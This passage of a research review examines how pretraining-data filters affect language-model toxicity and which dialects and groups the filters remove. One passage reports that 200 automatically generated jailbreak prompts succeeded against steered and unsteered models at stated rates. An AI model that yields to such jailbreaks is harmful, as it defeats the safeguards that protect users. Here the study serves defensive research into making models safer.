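The US government has adopted part of the conservative case. ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) summarises a July 2025 order directing federal agencies to buy truth-seeking, ideologically neutral language models. If no filter can be neutral, as critics on both sides argue, it is unclear how a developer could fully comply. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* agrees that chatbots have leaned liberal, but says political pressure to make them lean conservative would be alarming.

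### Why developers filter anyway

Developers can reply that they need some standard and theirs produces better models. Raw web text is full of repeated privacy policies, stray code and pornography, and Gururangan and colleagues accept that some selection is inevitable. DataComp-LM's experiments also showed that selection has measurable benefits.

However, the need for some standard doesn't justify any particular one. In those same experiments, a quite different reference corpus beat GPT-3's, so developers can choose among standards, though they seldom explain their choice. Stricter filtering doesn't always help either. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Leo Gao in which aggressive use of a GPT-3-style filter made models worse at later tasks.

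A model's improvement on the usual tests doesn't show what it has lost about house inspection or how people write in rural counties, because those tests cover school subjects, reasoning and common sense. Developers also can't defend these losses as necessary for removing hate, because when Stranisci and Hardmeier built their own version of GPT-3's filter, it left most of the toxic text in place.

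The critics' evidence is also incomplete. Neither the school newspaper study nor *AboutMe* trained a language model on the filtered text, so neither shows that filtering makes a chatbot serve rural people or home inspectors worse. Some of the filters' preference for certain subjects may also be avoidable. Olmo 3's developers sorted pages by topic before weighting them by quality, which let them compare a page about plumbing with other pages about plumbing.

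Gururangan and colleagues would go further and give up on a general-purpose collection, because the best training text depends on what the model is for. That advice suits a developer building a tool for one profession, but a company that sells the same chatbot to everyone would find it much harder to follow.

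## Does removing toxic text make the finished model less toxic?

The main experiments agree that filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data makes a base model less toxic. But most people use finished models, and post-training has changed how those behave. The few researchers who have tested filtering and post-training together used small models, and in some of their results the filtered model ended up worse.

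### How researchers measure toxic output

The usual test comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each sentence in half. A model receives the first half as a prompt and continues it 25 separate times, writing up to 20 tokens each time, and Perspective scores every continuation. The main result is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

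This measure can make fairly rare behaviour look common. If every continuation had a 2.7% chance of being toxic, a model would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for about half of the prompts. GPT-3 did so for 50% of the harmless prompts and 87% of the toxic ones.

Gehman and colleagues also tested CTRL, a model that takes a code specifying the kind of text to imitate. With no prompt, it was much less toxic than the other models when it imitated Wikipedia. But when given harmless prompts from the web, it produced something toxic for 44% of them when imitating Wikipedia, compared with 50% when imitating web pages. Both versions are the same model with a different code, although the paper describes the Wikipedia version as trained on Wikipedia alone. The result therefore doesn't show how a model trained only on Wikipedia would behave.

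Training GPT-2 further on about 150,000 web documents had a larger effect. Its figure for harmless prompts fell from 48% to 23% when the documents were non-toxic and rose to 77% when they were toxic. Preventing GPT-2 from writing any word on Shutterstock's list lowered the figure only to 43%.

All of these figures depend on Perspective, which Jigsaw built for comments written by people. Three of the researchers agreed with Perspective's toxicity ratings on 88% of 100 web documents, but on only 80% of 100 texts generated by GPT-2.

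### Where the scores and human raters disagreed

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing every document that Perspective scored above a toxicity threshold. They also tried an output filter, in which the model wrote up to four continuations and a separate classifier accepted the first one it scored as clean, or the least toxic of the four if none passed. The table shows how often at least one of 25 attempts was toxic.

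| Training text | C4 documents kept | No prompt | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 as published | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| C4 as published, with output filter | 100% | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| Threshold 0.05, with output filter | 22% | 1% | 1% | 8% |

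Filtering the training data made the model less toxic, but the output filter alone reduced toxicity more than the strictest training filter did, without discarding any training text. Using both gave the lowest measured toxicity.

Welbl and colleagues then had 49 annotators judge the continuations, with at least three people rating each one. The annotators also rated the filtered models as less toxic on average. When the prompts were tweets, for example, the average toxicity rating fell from about 0.1 to 0.04 for one group of tweets and 0.02 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1.

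The annotators judged that most of the continuations Perspective still scored above 0.75 after strong filtering were false alarms. Of the most heavily filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". When a model writes less abuse, there are fewer real cases for Perspective to flag, so false alarms make up a larger share of what it flags. Beyond some point, lowering the score further may only teach the model to avoid harmless words.

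The strictest filter, which kept 22% of documents, also made the model worse at predicting text. The model predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50% to 35%. However, annotators noticed little difference in how grammatical or understandable its writing was.

### What milder filters cost

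Longpre and colleagues tried less drastic filters and measured their effects on other abilities. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, changing one feature of the training text at a time. The figures below are percentage changes from a model trained on all of C4, without applying its blocklist.

| Text removed from C4 | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
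|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Pages with a blocklisted word | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | not reported |
| The least toxic pages | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The toxic output column averages the changes on three sets of prompts: toxic and harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and prompts about gender, race and religion. Before testing how well each model recognised toxic text, the researchers trained it further on labelled examples of hateful or offensive text.

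Down to a threshold of 0.5, the losses were small compared with the fall in toxic output. At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier reduced toxic output almost as much as the blocklist did while removing about a third less text.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that question answering may have got worse because there was less text to train on. That can't be the whole explanation, since removing the least toxic 8% also shrank the collection, yet the resulting model answered questions better. A model trained after removing the same amount of text at random would help to separate the effect of having less text from the effect of which text was removed, but the paper reports no such model.

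Filtering did much less to stop a model from continuing toxic prompts with more toxic text. Even at the 0.3 threshold, 55% of toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. For a model trained on a similarly filtered version of the Pile, the figure was 79%.

### Quality filters and the removal of Wikipedia

Quality filtering, by contrast, increased toxic output. Longpre and colleagues used the classifier behind Google's PaLM to remove between 9% and 54% of C4. Average question-answering scores rose by 0.7% to 2.5%, but toxic output rose by 7% to 11%. The swearing and sex in well-edited books might explain why a preference for good prose lets in toxic text. But that doesn't explain why toxic output also rose, by nearly 10%, when the researchers removed the highest-quality pages instead.

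The quality filter may increase toxic output less than it appears to. The paper gives two sets of figures for a model trained on all of C4, and on prompts about gender, race and religion, the gap between them is roughly as large as the filter's apparent effect. Compared with the higher figures, toxic output rises by only about 3% to 6%.

Longpre and colleagues also removed one source at a time from the Pile. Removing Wikipedia, which was about 2% of the text, seemed to affect toxicity more than knowledge. Toxic output rose by 4.2%, while average question-answering scores fell by only 0.3%. Even on questions based on Wikipedia, scores fell by just 1.3%, probably because books and web pages cover many of the same facts.

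That 4.2% is weak evidence, however. It comes from a single run, and about two-thirds of it comes from the harmless prompts, where the share with a toxic continuation rose from 45.4% to 49.4%. Elsewhere the paper gives 44.4% for the model trained on the full Pile, so a difference of about a point may be noise. Removing books had a larger effect, lowering toxic output by 6.2% and question-answering performance by 2.7%.

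### Adding 4chan on purpose

All these results concern models without safety training. Longpre and colleagues advised developers to preserve a model's ability to recognise toxicity and to control its output later. Li and colleagues tested that advice in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*.

They began with a toy model, small enough for them to measure directly how much its concepts overlapped. Three generators produced its training data, each cycling through the same four symbols in its own way, which gave the model 12 features to represent. The model's internal state had only four dimensions, so the features had to share space. If each feature *i* has a direction *v*ᵢ of length one, its entanglement is its overlap with whichever other feature it resembles most:

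Eᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* other than *i*

With *N* features in *M* dimensions, the highest entanglement is at least √((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)). For 12 features in four dimensions, that is √(8/44), or about 0.43. Li and colleagues made one generator's sequences rare and found that its features were more entangled than the rest. As they added more of those sequences, the entanglement of its features fell towards the average for the other features, about 0.8.

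To test whether toxicity behaves like the rare generator, the researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They used the same 20 billion tokens of C4 for every version, but varied the share of posts from 4chan's notoriously racist and sexist "politically incorrect" board from 0% to 25% of the mixture. They trained each version twice.

The 4chan text helped the model represent toxicity. Probes reading the internal activity of the 25% version were about one percentage point more accurate on average, and more of its attention heads yielded highly accurate probes, which matters because steering uses only the best heads.

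The next table compares the clean model with the 10% version, which gave the best results under steering. Toxicity is the Perspective score out of 100, and loss is the average error in predicting web text.

| Control method | Toxigen: clean | Toxigen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
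| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without any control, the model trained on 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the clean model, but with every control method it was less toxic. The benefit was small with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from sample answers, and large with preference training, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Preference training matters most here because commercial developers use methods like it, whereas few are known to steer their models' internal activity.

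The steering results look less impressive when the models are compared at similar loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model with medium steering had a toxicity of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, about the same as the clean model with strong steering, which had 13.3 at 2.88. The 4chan model kept a large advantage on Toxigen, but the researchers had also used Toxigen texts to train the probes, which may have contributed to that advantage.

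The researchers also attacked the models with 200 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. Without steering, about 80% succeeded against each model. With strong steering, 46% succeeded against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model, a difference of 15 prompts that could be due to chance.

### Why the result may not apply to large models

Li and colleagues trained their models on only 20 to 26 billion tokens, whereas large models are now trained on trillions. A filter can leave a model with almost no knowledge of hate speech when the collection is that small, but probably not at current scale. Suppose that 0.3% of a 10-trillion-token collection is hateful or violent, the rate Mendu and colleagues estimated for C4, and that a filter misses 56% of that text, as HarmFormer did. About 17 billion tokens of it would remain, nearly as much as all the C4 text in Li and colleagues' experiment.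 A large filtered model might therefore still learn enough about hate speech for developers to control it, which would weaken the argument for keeping the text that filters catch.

Larger models also have more dimensions, so their concepts may overlap less. In a similar result for medicine, Rathi and Radford found that models trained on filtered text were slightly worse at recognising medical text, and that this gap closed as the models grew. Toxicity may be different because it depends more on how people use ordinary words.

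The choice of 4chan is another problem. Li and colleagues added posts from this one forum to a collection that a blocklist had already cleaned. They didn't compare ordinary web text before and after filtering, although developers have to choose between the two. A developer who stops filtering would let in insults from comment sections, hateful essays, violent fiction and many harmless pages that a classifier had misjudged.

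Reliance on Perspective is a problem in nearly all of this research. Longpre and colleagues used it both to remove toxic text and to grade the models' output. A politely worded claim that one race is less intelligent could pass the filter and teach the model to write similar claims, which could then pass the test. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), which proposes a different way to make models less toxic, knowingly gave its filtering baseline this advantage by using one classifier for both filtering and grading. Li and colleagues trained their probes on human labels but also graded the output with Perspective. Of these experiments, only Welbl and colleagues' included a substantial check by human raters.

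### Newer experiments

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Li and colleagues' work. *Safety Pretraining* comes closest to testing the same idea, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. It gave each model safety training, then trained it further on school mathematics, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training, and then measured how often the model complied with harmful requests.

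The model trained on unfiltered text gave harmful responses 38.8% of the time. Training only on the text rated safest raised the figure to 43.8%. The researchers think this model had never seen unsafe material and so hadn't learned how to respond to it. Adding rewritten versions of moderately unsafe text lowered the figure to 33.6%, adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons based on harmful text lowered it to 20%. The lowest figure, about 8%, came from also marking unsafe passages with a special tag during pretraining and steering the model away from text likely to produce the tag.

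This result is consistent with Li and colleagues' conclusion that deletion alone can backfire, but it doesn't support leaving harmful text as it is, since rewriting and labelling did much better. The test measured compliance with harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or hacking, and a model can refuse those and still make sexist remarks. Every model's compliance rate was close to zero right after safety training, so the pretraining text made little visible difference on this test until the models were trained further on mathematics.

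Rewriting risks losing facts. In one of the paper's examples, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. The printed excerpt mentions neither Duluth nor the date. Other teams have continued with the approach. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used Gemini to rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from the same 4chan board, aiming to remove the abuse and keep any useful knowledge. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrote only the toxic passages of a text and report that models trained on the result produced less toxic output.

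Researchers disagree about how much of the pretraining text's influence survives post-training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models trained on either safety-related text or ordinary web text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After identical post-training, safe behaviour had eroded less with the safety text, scoring 35.7 on a measure of erosion for one set of unsafe prompts, compared with 51.2 without it. Tice and colleagues filtered out text about badly behaved AI and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models largely disappeared after post-training when both had also been trained on stories about well-behaved AI. They concluded that the small benefit didn't justify the complexity of filtering, but neither experiment removed hateful text.

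Filtering may also become less useful for improving a model's general abilities. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models trained for long enough tolerate low-quality text and even benefit from it. It predicts that eventually no existing filter will beat training directly on Common Crawl. That would remove one reason to filter, but the finding is about performance. A model can get better at predicting text while becoming more abusive.

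Developers continue to combine filtering with safety training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content before training, then using a separate safety-trained model to teach the final one. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had explained how they checked whether it worked.

### An experiment that could settle the question

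A convincing test would need models of roughly current size, trained from scratch on trillions of tokens of web text that no blocklist had already cleaned. A developer would train four versions:

- one on the whole collection
- one with the toxic text removed
- one with the toxic text rewritten
- one with an equal amount of harmless text removed at random

The last version would show how much of any change came from having less text. The developer would then give all four the same post-training, including preference training, and test them with and without guardrails.

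People from varied backgrounds should judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Any classifier used alongside them should be unrelated to the one that filtered the text. Perspective's closure means researchers need a replacement anyway.

The test should include many ordinary conversations. If one model gave a toxic answer once in 10,000 conversations and another once in 20,000, the developer would need roughly half a million conversations with each to detect the difference reliably. Classifiers could screen most of these, and people could check the conversations they flagged and a sample of those they passed.

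If the filtered model were less toxic in those conversations, developers would have a good reason to accept losing some text. If the two models were equally toxic, a company that keeps its weights private would gain little from filtering out hateful text. A developer of open-weight models would also need to compare all four versions after further fine-tuning, because the small models in *Safety Pretraining* differed most at that stage.

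## Which people and dialects do harm filters remove?

Audits suggest that some common harm filters are more likely to remove text if it is written in African American English, is about gay or transgender people, or mentions women. This unevenness matters because wrongly removing, say, 3% of harmless pages would matter little if the loss fell evenly on everyone who writes online. Part of the difference comes from mistakes about harmless writing. Another part probably comes from removing pornography, which mentions some groups more than others, and the audits have trouble separating these two causes.

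### Dialect and the people who label tweets

African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar, which many Black Americans speak in at least some settings. In this dialect, "I saw his ass yesterday" is an ordinary way of saying "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second a score of 6%.

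"The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection" tested whether the bias begins with the labels that classifiers learn from. It used two collections of tweets that paid online workers had labelled, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. A program estimated each tweet's dialect by comparing its words with those typical of tweets from areas with different racial make-up. In the smaller collection, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" and −0.06 with "hate speech". In the larger one, the correlations were 0.35 with "abusive" and 0.14 with "hateful". The workers seem to have objected to the wording of these tweets much more than to any hatred in them.

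Classifiers trained on these labels wrongly flagged tweets in African American English more often than tweets in white-aligned English, meaning the English typical of white Americans' tweets. The first marked 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The second marked 26.0% and 4.5% respectively as abusive. It also missed 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that workers had labelled as spam, abusive or hateful, but only 4.2% of such tweets in African American English. These figures count a tweet as inoffensive if the workers found it inoffensive. If the workers mistook inoffensive tweets in African American English for offensive ones, the true gap is wider.

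Sap and colleagues also ran the first classifier on tweets from survey participants who had stated their race, so they didn't have to guess at dialect. On average, the classifier gave African American participants' tweets a 20.0% probability of being offensive and white participants' tweets 13.5%. The researchers acknowledge that treating this gap as bias assumes the two groups' tweets are equally toxic on average.

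Their last experiment doesn't rely on that assumption. They had workers rate 1,351 tweets. Some saw only the tweet, others also saw its estimated dialect, and others were prompted to think about the writer's likely race. For tweets in African American English, workers who saw only the tweet judged that it could offend someone 42.5% of the time. The figure was 33.1% among workers who saw the dialect and 30.1% among those prompted to consider race. Since all three groups rated the same tweets, differences in content can't explain the drop. Some workers may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced, but failure to recognise the dialect probably explains at least part of the higher rate among those who saw only the tweet.

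### What the C4 blocklist removed

Blocklists don't learn from labelled examples, but they can have a similar effect if some communities use the listed words casually. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* used the same dialect program as Sap and colleagues to compare C4 with a version made without the blocklist.

| Most likely dialect of the document | Share that the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
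| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other English | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

The 42% is less reliable than it looks, because the dialect program was trained on tweets and does poorly on web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English with training in linguistics to read 1,054 texts from C4 that the program had picked out. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the program rated 50% to 60% likely to be in it, but in only 23% of those it rated more than 90% likely. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and musicians' names, such as Lil Wayne, so some of what the blocklist removed was probably music spam.

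Deas and colleagues found better evidence that the blocklist removes the dialect itself. They used a second program that looks for 17 grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he running". All 17 were rarer in the version of C4 filtered with the blocklist. So it is fairly clear that the blocklist makes the dialect rarer, but not by how much.

The three native speakers also judged whether texts stereotyped the dialect or its speakers. The blocklist had removed many texts that did, but the three still found stereotypes in 24.5% of the texts it left. This figure deserves little weight because they agreed about stereotypes no more often than chance would predict.

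Newer filters mostly show the same pattern. Of the 16 language, quality and toxicity filters the team tried, 13 were more likely to remove texts labelled as African American English than texts labelled as white-aligned. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good writing, which is surprising because Wikipedia's prose is so unlike the dialect. But the team tested the filters on texts for which the dialect program was at least 80% sure, the range in which the readers had found the dialect least often. These exceptions may reflect how Wikipedia-based filters treat lists of rappers.

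The blocklist also removed many pages because of whom they discussed. Of the 22 groups of identity terms examined in the C4 audit, words for sexual orientation, including "heterosexual" as well as "gay" and "lesbian", were the most strongly associated with removal. The researchers read a random sample of 50 removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay". They judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, and several concerned same-sex marriage or dating. A developer would therefore have wanted most, but not all, of these removals.

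To find out what else the blocklist had removed, the audit sorted 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. The others covered subjects such as medicine, law, religion, video games and infant care. Some consisted of hate speech, so not all of the remaining 69% were harmless. The blocklist removed about 30 million documents from C4. If the sample is representative, roughly 20 million of them were not mainly about sex.

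### How detoxified models handle dialect

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested whether making GPT-2 less toxic also makes it serve anyone worse, which counts of removed pages don't show. They tried four methods. One trained the model further on non-toxic comments, two (PPLM and GeDi) steered it away from toxic words as it wrote, and the fourth had it write ten continuations and kept the least toxic. All four relied on a public collection of comments that people had labelled for toxicity. None filtered the pretraining data, so the results bear on what biased labels do to a model, and only indirectly on pretraining filters.

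PPLM raised the model's perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Ordinary GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. With GeDi at the strongest setting the researchers tried, it was almost 400 times as high. That figure overstates the practical damage, because perplexity becomes enormous when a method makes even one word nearly impossible, however easy the rest of the sentence is to predict.

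The human ratings are easier to interpret. Workers compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 half-tweets with ordinary GPT-2's. Every detoxification method made the output less toxic, but the continuations of tweets in African American English were consistently worse in relevance, fluency and style than those of white-aligned tweets. For example, workers preferred GeDi to ordinary GPT-2 for staying on topic only half as often when the tweet was in African American English as when it was white-aligned. The tweets came from a collection that expresses the same messages in both dialects, so differences in subject matter can't explain much of this gap.

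GPT-2 dates from 2019, and developers now use different methods. Reward models are closer to current practice. These programs learn from people's ratings and then score a chatbot's answers during post-training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models' scores agreed with human preferences about 4% less often for text in African American English than for mainstream white English. The models often gave the dialect lower scores, and steered conversations towards mainstream English even when the user had written in the dialect.

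Users may not mind the steering. Deas and colleagues cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that answer in mainstream English. For these users, a chatbot that misunderstands their dialect is worse than one that doesn't reply in it.

Safety training may reduce some differences in how models respond to dialects, while biased toxicity labels increase others. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with an "uncensored" version of the same model. Removing the safeguards lowered accuracy on questions in African American English by only 1%, but it made the model change its answering style more in response to the dialect.

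### Mentions of women and men

Other audits have looked at whom a text mentions instead of who wrote it. Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents and about 128,000 mentions of people. They used software to match the names to Wikidata, a database related to Wikipedia that records people's gender and birthplace. They divided the people into "Western" and "post-colonial", a group that also includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. Then they measured the percentage of mentions that each of seven filters removed.

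| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's blocklist | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| HateBase, a list of slurs | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check, used for the Pile | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
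| Quality filter based on Reddit links | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The blocklist removed mentions of Western women at nearly twice the rate for Western men, but it removed so few mentions overall that the balance between the sexes hardly changed. Women's share of all mentions fell from 21.5% before filtering to 21.2% afterwards, going by the table. The quality filter based on Reddit links would raise their share to 24.7%, because it removed a larger share of the mentions of men. Stranisci and Hardmeier discount the quality filters' effect on men because those filters don't reliably remove harmful text, but a developer who wants to know how often a collection mentions women has to count every filter. The larger imbalance existed before filtering, partly because Wikidata covers more men than women.

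Some removals were clearly accidental. The blocklist's five most frequent matches were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". "Dick" is also a man's name, so the list may well have removed sentences about Dick Cheney. Earlier researchers had narrowed down HateBase, a database of hateful terms, and its most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white".

The occupations of the people removed suggest that much of the gap between women and men had another cause. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the men whom harm filters removed were mostly actors, writers and politicians, who were also the men mentioned most often overall. Among Western women, the filters most often removed pornographic actors, an occupation that was not among these women's five most common before filtering.

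### The audit of filters and guardrails

Stranisci and colleagues extended this work to transgender people and to the three guardrails discussed earlier. They searched about 103,000 Common Crawl documents for sentences that mention people's gender or origin. The table shows how often each system flagged sentences mentioning each group. HateBERT is a classifier trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The Qwen3Guard figures include sentences it labeled "controversial".

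| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| HateBase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

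The blocklist and all three guardrails flagged transgender mentions 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones. The other three filters did not, so the results do not fully support the paper's conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups. The paper's table also shows that Llama Guard flagged 18.9% of non-binary mentions and MD-Judge 23.8%, both below the rates for men. This contradicts the paper's description of the guardrails as uniformly more sensitive to mentions of anyone other than men.

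The most extreme result was for sentences mentioning people from Central America. The blocklist flagged 99.3% of them and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, compared with 26.2% for Llama Guard across other regions. An ordinary sample of writing about Guatemala or Panama would not produce rates this high, so a more likely explanation is a batch of near-identical advertisements from one or two websites. The paper calculates its confidence intervals as if each sentence were independent, so such a batch would still make the result look highly significant.

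A more basic problem is that the researchers included only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the table doesn't show how often a system would flag an ordinary sentence about a transgender person. Suppose the filters flagged 10 of 1,000 sentences about one group and 100 of 1,000 about another, and a guardrail then flagged 5 of the 10 and 30 of the 100. The audit's method would give rates of 50% and 30%, making the first group look worse treated, although the guardrail had flagged six times as many sentences about the second.

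Even that description of the set may be inaccurate. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%. They add up to only 77% for cisgender mentions and about the same for men. Either the rates include some sentences that no filter flagged, or the figures contain an error.

### How much of the gap is a difference in content

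A higher flag rate can mean that a system misjudges harmless text about a group, or that more of that text is harmful. A guardrail flags a share *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of the sentences about the group, where *p* is again the harmful share, *r* is the catch rate and *f* is the false alarm rate.

Suppose a guardrail catches 60% of harmful sentences and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, whether they mention men or women. If 19% of the sentences about men and 40% of those about women are pornographic or otherwise harmful, it will flag 19.5% and 30% of them, respectively, which almost exactly matches Llama Guard's figures. But the results would be the same if 19% of the sentences were harmful in both groups and the guardrail wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless sentences about women and still 10% of those about men. These inputs are hypothetical, and the audit didn't measure anything that would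 show which explanation is correct.

Several findings suggest that content explains much of the gap between women and men. The filters that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested removed pornographic actors more than any other group of Western women. In the audit, the blocklist made up mostly of sexual words had by far the largest gap. The guardrails also agreed with that blocklist much more than with the other filters, with a kappa of about 0.50 for MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard and 0.25 for Llama Guard. They may have learned to react to the same words regardless of context, but they may equally have recognised the same pornography.

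Removing pornography that names women doesn't obviously wrong them, and it could help them if it keeps a model from linking women with sex. But the C4 audit found harmless pages about gay and lesbian life among those removed. If most web pages that use the word "lesbian" are pornographic, a blocklist may remove most of that pornography and still do harm by also removing articles about marriage law.

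The evidence is weaker for mentions of transgender people. Writers rarely call a cisgender person "cisgender," so the comparison group probably consists largely of people whom the software identified by name. An article about a named politician and a page that uses the word "transgender" are likely to differ in many ways besides gender. A fairer test would compare sentences that differ only in the word for the group.

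### What two students would have kept

In the audit, two undergraduate linguistics students, a man and a woman, read 500 flagged sentences and decided whether to keep or remove each one after considering what harm either choice might cause. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters had flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails had flagged.

Keeping a text in the training data can also cause harm. For example, all four filters passed an advertisement for webcam performers that promised viewers new thrills from women using interactive sex toys. All three guardrails flagged it, and one student thought it treated sex workers as objects. A model trained on many such advertisements might associate women with sex work more strongly.

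A sentence from what seems to be a review shows the harm of removal more clearly. It praised two characters: a young lesbian, whom it described with a reclaimed slur, and a Black drag queen apparently based on the activist Sylvia Rivera. Some of the systems flagged the sentence, but the students would have kept it. A model trained without such sentences learns less about how people write admiringly about queer characters.

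It was hard to predict how the students would distinguish between the two kinds of harm. They also recommended keeping an advertisement for escorts in Hyderabad, arguing that sex workers might feel unrepresented without it. It is difficult to see why that argument would justify keeping one advertisement but not the other.

The 88.5% is not an error rate for filters in normal use, because the researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and these are presumably harder to judge than typical ones. The students agreed with each other on 85% of the sentences, with a kappa of only 0.46. If they chose removal about equally often, each wanted to remove about one sentence in six, and both wanted to remove the same sentence about one time in eleven. If a sentence counts as removed only when both students wanted it removed, they kept about 91% of the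 whole sample, almost the same as their rates for flagged sentences. A flag may therefore have been almost no guide to what the students would remove from this sample, possibly because of how the researchers selected the sentences.

The students also judged single sentences, while C4's blocklist removes whole pages, so their choices don't show how many of those pages they would have kept.

### Text that people had already judged harmless

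Another approach is to test filters on harmless text. For *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 sentences containing queer slang from film and television subtitles, Reddit posts and podcasts. They kept only sentences they considered harmless, and 33 volunteers with a range of genders and sexualities checked some of them. Hate speech classifiers still gave higher toxicity scores to slang from African American and Latino queer communities than to other queer slang. This is better evidence of bias than a difference in flag rates on the open web, because people had already judged the sentences harmless, although the higher scores may reflect more swearing in some of the slang.

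Veloso and colleagues then tested models with about a billion parameters, each trained on a different collection of text. Models that were less inclined to favour hostile statements about queer people tended to be worse at predicting queer slang. One possible reason is that some collections contain less abuse of queer people but also less of their own conversation. The experiment can't confirm this, because the collections also differed in other ways.

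When the team trained a small OLMo model further on the slang sentences, its bias score fell for every queer community in the test. A developer who wants to keep a harm filter could therefore try to offset its mistakes by adding harmless writing from the people whose text it removes most often.

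## How accurate and complete is Wikipedia?

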